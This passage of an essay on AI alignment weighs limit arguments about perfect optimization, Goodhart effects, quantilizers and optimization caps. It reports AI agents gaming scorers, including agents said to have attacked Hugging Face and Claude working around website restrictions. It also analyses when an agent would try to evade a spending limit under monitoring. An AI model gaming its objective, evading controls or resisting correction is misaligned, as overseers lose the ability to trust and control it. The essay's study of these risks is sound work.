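A perfect optimizer would find those steps anyway, so the argument from perfect optimization implies that image classifiers are dangerous too. Ngo concluded that some other argument must explain why people worry more about agents. Shah answered that developers will build riskier systems first, and that superintelligent image classifiers have little commercial value. He would be somewhat worried if people really tried to build one, though less than about an agent, because a classifier can do so little. He had used "optimization" to mean skill at pursuing goals, whether that skill comes from training or planning.

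On that definition, events have supported Shah's view. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were far from perfect optimizers, yet they deliberately looked for ways to satisfy a scorer. They also had everything that Ngo's classifier lacked, including knowledge of what a scorer is and a way to act on the internet. This supports Ngo's argument that the danger depends on these factors as well as on the strength of the search.

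Assuming perfect optimization can also hide a danger. Ngo expected a catastrophe, if one came, to result from systems that learn goals nobody specified, like the agent that ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin. In the limit this can't happen, because perfect training by definition yields a system that does exactly what its objective rewards. *Take Goodhart Seriously* calls this the Objective Satisfaction Assumption. It would hold with unlimited computing power, an unrestricted choice of models and training data that match the world exactly. Without these, training stops at an imperfect solution, the best available model may still be inadequate, and the data may support a rule that fails elsewhere. Shah worried about both badly written objectives and wrongly learned goals, but his limit argument covers only the objectives.

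### Can a warning without a probability guide anyone?

Shah said his argument wasn't a prediction, since researchers might change their methods anyway. It showed only that somebody had to do the work of changing them.

Ngo found Shah's argument unhelpful. He compared it to warning that everyone will die if humanity forgets to eat next year, which is true and easy to understand but useless. He also imagined the whole field agreeing with Shah and then carrying out its existing plans for the next fifty years. Shah could not object, because he had never said how likely those plans were to end badly. There are also many ways to extrapolate from the present. A baby that kept growing at its current rate would soon be the size of the Earth, while extrapolating from the fact that AI has never taken over the world would predict no danger.

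Shah answered that nobody has to do research or coordinate anything to make people eat, whereas nobody knew how to fix the problem he had described. That is a good answer, but it is also a rough estimate of whether the problem will be solved without special effort. Ngo is therefore right that the warning needs a probability. A rough one is enough for a researcher choosing what to work on, who mainly needs to know that a solution isn't already on its way, but a government deciding whether to halt a technology needs much more than that.

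Shah was addressing AI researchers, who can affect whether the condition in the warning holds. He thought they would find "if we don't do this, we are in trouble" clearer, and more likely to be correct, than a percentage that already accounts for everyone's future efforts.

### Designing against the strongest search

A limit argument can be useful even if no system reaches the limit. Engineers can test a bridge with a load that no traffic will ever produce, without predicting that such a load will occur. In unbounded analysis, researchers use limits to identify what nobody yet understands. A designer can also use them to find flaws, by asking what the strongest possible search would do with a particular objective.

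Garrabrant (2018), in *Optimization Amplifies*, explains why a weaker test may not be enough. A number drawn at random from a standard bell curve has about a 1 in 30,000 chance of exceeding 4. If someone draws a million numbers and selects the largest, it will almost certainly exceed 4, since the chance that it doesn't is less than 1 in 10 trillion.

His other example shows how a tiny change in the objective can reverse the result. In it, we draw numbers at random between 0 and 1 and keep the one farthest from 0.499. The best possible number is 1, which is slightly farther from 0.499 than 0 is. If we change 0.499 to 0.501, the best possible number becomes 0.

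| Numbers drawn | Chance of keeping the highest, target 0.499 | Chance of keeping the highest, target 0.501 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51 percent | 49 percent |
| 1,000 | 93 percent | 7 percent |
| 10,000 | all but 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

A tester who drew ten numbers at a time would hardly notice a difference between the targets. With 10,000 draws, the targets lead to opposite ends of the range. An objective that looks almost right in weak tests can be completely wrong under a strong search. This is why Garrabrant thinks AI safety needs a mathematician's precision as well as a scientist's. He wants the kind of understanding that engineers have of steam engines and rockets, not proof that a system is safe, which he calls "an impossibly high standard".

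The standard is too strict where nothing is searching for the flaw. Garrabrant's own example concerns the number 82,000, which uses only the digits 0 and 1 in bases 2 through 5. Nobody has proved that no number above 1 does so in bases 2 through 6, but a rough probability estimate suggests that one is extremely unlikely to exist, and a check of every number up to 2,000 digits found none. He would rather bet the world on there being no such number than accept a 1 percent chance of destruction. One reader objected that the example undermines his case, because a superintelligence couldn't make such a number exist, and some bets about AI safety might be equally good. The objection has force when safety depends on a fixed fact, but less when it depends on nobody finding a loophole that is probably there.

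A test at the limit also can't rank designs if they all fail it. Almost anything developers can build would fail, because a proxy can fail even if it misjudges only a minute share of states. But in the earlier example of misjudged states, the better proxy withstood twice as much optimization pressure as the worse one. Measuring how much pressure each design withstands shows that difference, which matters to a developer who has to choose between two flawed systems.

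### Limits that somebody has to build

Critics often answer limit arguments by pointing out a missing constraint, but a constraint can be missing from the model or from the real system. Physicists needed only to correct their model of the hot oven, without changing the oven. If a model of an AI agent omits a spending limit, the model may be accurate, because the agent may not have one. In that case, someone still has to design the limit, install it and keep it working.

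How hard an agent tries to get around such a limit depends on what happens if it fails. Suppose an agent cares only about finishing its task, and a budget lowers its chance of success from 90 to 80 percent. If a failed attempt to get around the budget has no consequences, the agent will try even when it is unlikely to succeed. If somebody is watching and a failed attempt ends the task, the agent will try only if the attempt is at least 89 percent likely to work, so the same budget restrains it much better.

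*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that training itself favors resistance to controls. Restricting what a system can do rules out some of the ways it could score highly, so stronger optimization tends to select behavior that gets around the restrictions. This isn't true in general, because training can also penalize evasion when the trainers detect it. But it fits the way Claude worked around restrictions on real websites.

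A critic who relies on such a limit is therefore predicting that developers will build it in time and that it will hold. Some researchers have tried to change how the agent chooses so that it doesn't work against the limit.

### An agent that doesn't take the best option

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take in the agent's place. The quantilizer ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top 10 percent, or the top 1 percent. Unlike an agent with capped utility, it doesn't maximize.

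Suppose the task is to make money on the stock market, and one in 10,000 of the actions an ordinary trader might take would earn the highest profit but crash the market. Suppose also that the crash has a harm of one million and every other action has a harm of zero.

| Who chooses | Chance of the crash | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trader | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| Quantilizer, top 10 percent | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
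| Quantilizer, top 1 percent | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| Maximizer | certain | 1,000,000 |

This is the worst case for the quantilizer. If the crash weren't among the most profitable actions, it would never choose it. The general rule follows from one inequality. If D(a) is the probability that the ordinary trader takes action a, and Q(a) is the probability that a quantilizer using the top fraction q takes it, then Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q. For any harm h(a) that can't be negative,

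$$\sum_a Q(a)\,h(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,h(a)$$

With q = 0.01, expected harm is at most a hundred times the trader's. The designer doesn't have to know which actions are harmful or how the proxy is wrong. Taylor also proved a converse, which *Explained simply quantilizers* gives in plain words. If all you know about the true harm is that ordinary behavior keeps its expected value within bounds, no other method gets a higher proxy score for the same worst-case expected harm.

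The rule is stricter than the KL penalty that developers use when training chatbots. That penalty averages over all answers, so in the earlier example with heavy-tailed rewards, a chatbot made an enormous reward ten trillion times more likely with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. A quantilizer using the top 1 percent can't make any answer more than a hundred times more likely.

A hundredfold increase in risk is harmless only if ordinary behavior is already very safe. It turns a risk of one in a billion into one in 10 million, but it can turn one in a thousand into one in ten.

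MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and a small calculation suggests why. Suppose a disaster requires five unusual steps in a row, and an ordinary person takes each with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The chance of all five is 1 in 10<sup>15</sup>. An agent that picks from the top 1 percent at every step can raise each probability to 1 in 10, and the chance of disaster to 1 in 100,000, which is ten billion times higher. If the agent instead chooses once from the top 1 percent of complete five-step plans, the chance of disaster can rise at most a hundredfold. Spreading that hundredfold limit evenly over five steps means choosing from the top 40 percent at each step, and over 100 steps, from roughly the top 95 percent. A quantilizer that is safe over a long task may therefore hardly differ from the person it imitates.

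The guarantee also assumes that whatever the proxy leaves out may be arbitrarily bad but can't be arbitrarily good, as *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) makes explicit. Suppose half of all ordinary actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden harm of 1,000. The average is zero, so ordinary behavior looks safe, but the top 1 percent by proxy score could consist entirely of harmful actions. If neither hidden benefits nor hidden harms are limited, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

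Carey tested the idea on three simple games, and trained optimizers exploited the proxy reward in all of them. In the first, a car had to reach a finish line, but its proxy rewarded being far to the right, so it stayed on the right-hand hill. In the second, a hopping robot had to move forward, but its proxy rewarded leaning forward, so it fell over. In the third, a pinball game, the player raised its proxy score by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

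Quantilizers did better than the optimizers in every game. The quantilizer using the top 1 percent was clearly better than plain imitation of human players on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games. The pinball result is disappointing because pinball was the only game in which the theory offered a guarantee. The quantilizers had to learn from recorded games, which was difficult in practice because the top 1 percent of the 380 pinball recordings is about four games.

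An agent that accepts any good enough result might also delegate the task by building a maximizer, which would certainly do well enough. According to MIRI, a quantilizer can avoid this if handing the decision to a maximizer is very unlikely under its distribution. That was a natural assumption in 2015, but people now give long tasks to powerful AI agents every day, so delegation would be common in a distribution based on current human behavior.

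### Stopping before the breaking point

*Take Goodhart Seriously* proposes a more direct limit by capping the optimization of general-purpose AI systems. We can't measure in advance how far a proxy will diverge from the true goal at the extremes, because we can't write the true goal as a formula. The paper infers that serious failure is a plausible default, and that failure may be irreversible if an agent can resist correction. It suggests stopping training early to leave a safety margin, or using models too small to be optimized further.

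The inference that loss is the default is the weakest step. The theorems behind it allow unlimited improvement as well as unlimited loss, and the tails of the two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked mostly harmless. Not knowing which case applies doesn't make loss the more likely one. The paper also lists imperfect training and limited models among the reasons systems miss their objectives, and its remedy, a cap, makes both worse. A cap may still help if a weak system fails harmlessly, but stopping training early wouldn't have taught the CoinRun agent to pursue the coin.

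The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted for picking the best of many answers gives a rough idea of how much a badly placed cap would reduce the gain in the true goal. The table shows that gain at different caps for two illustrative proxies, one that starts to fail at 4 nats of divergence and a better one that starts to fail at 100.

| Cap on divergence | Gain if the peak is at 4 nats | Gain if the peak is at 100 nats |
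|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 4 nats | 1 | 1.8 |
| 25 nats | −1.25 | 3.75 |
| 100 nats | −15 | 5 |

A cap of 1 nat is safe with either proxy, but it loses a quarter of the possible gain with the weaker proxy and about four fifths with the better one. A cap of 25 nats keeps most of the gain with the better proxy, but with the weaker one the result is worse than with no optimization.

Where mistakes are reversible, increasing optimization gradually and watching the results sacrifices less than a fixed cap. Doctors can't calculate the best dose of a new drug in advance, so they start low, raise it gradually and watch the patient. Developers can likewise optimize a proxy in small steps if they have a better measure to check it against. The case for a cap therefore depends mainly on the claim that crossing the breaking point can't be undone, and less on not knowing where that point is.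 That claim is plausible for a system that could escape human control, but much less so for a content recommender. A cap on all general-purpose systems would give up benefits from many uses where people could have watched for problems and stopped.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* doesn't estimate those lost benefits or specify what unit the cap should use. A limit on training steps or model size wouldn't stop a finished system from searching longer on each task, or stop thousands of copies from sharing their results. Better algorithms would get more optimization out of the same number of steps, so regulators would have to keep lowering the limit to hold the amount of optimization constant. If only one developer accepted a cap, it would lose the benefits of further optimization while its competitors continued toward the same breaking point.
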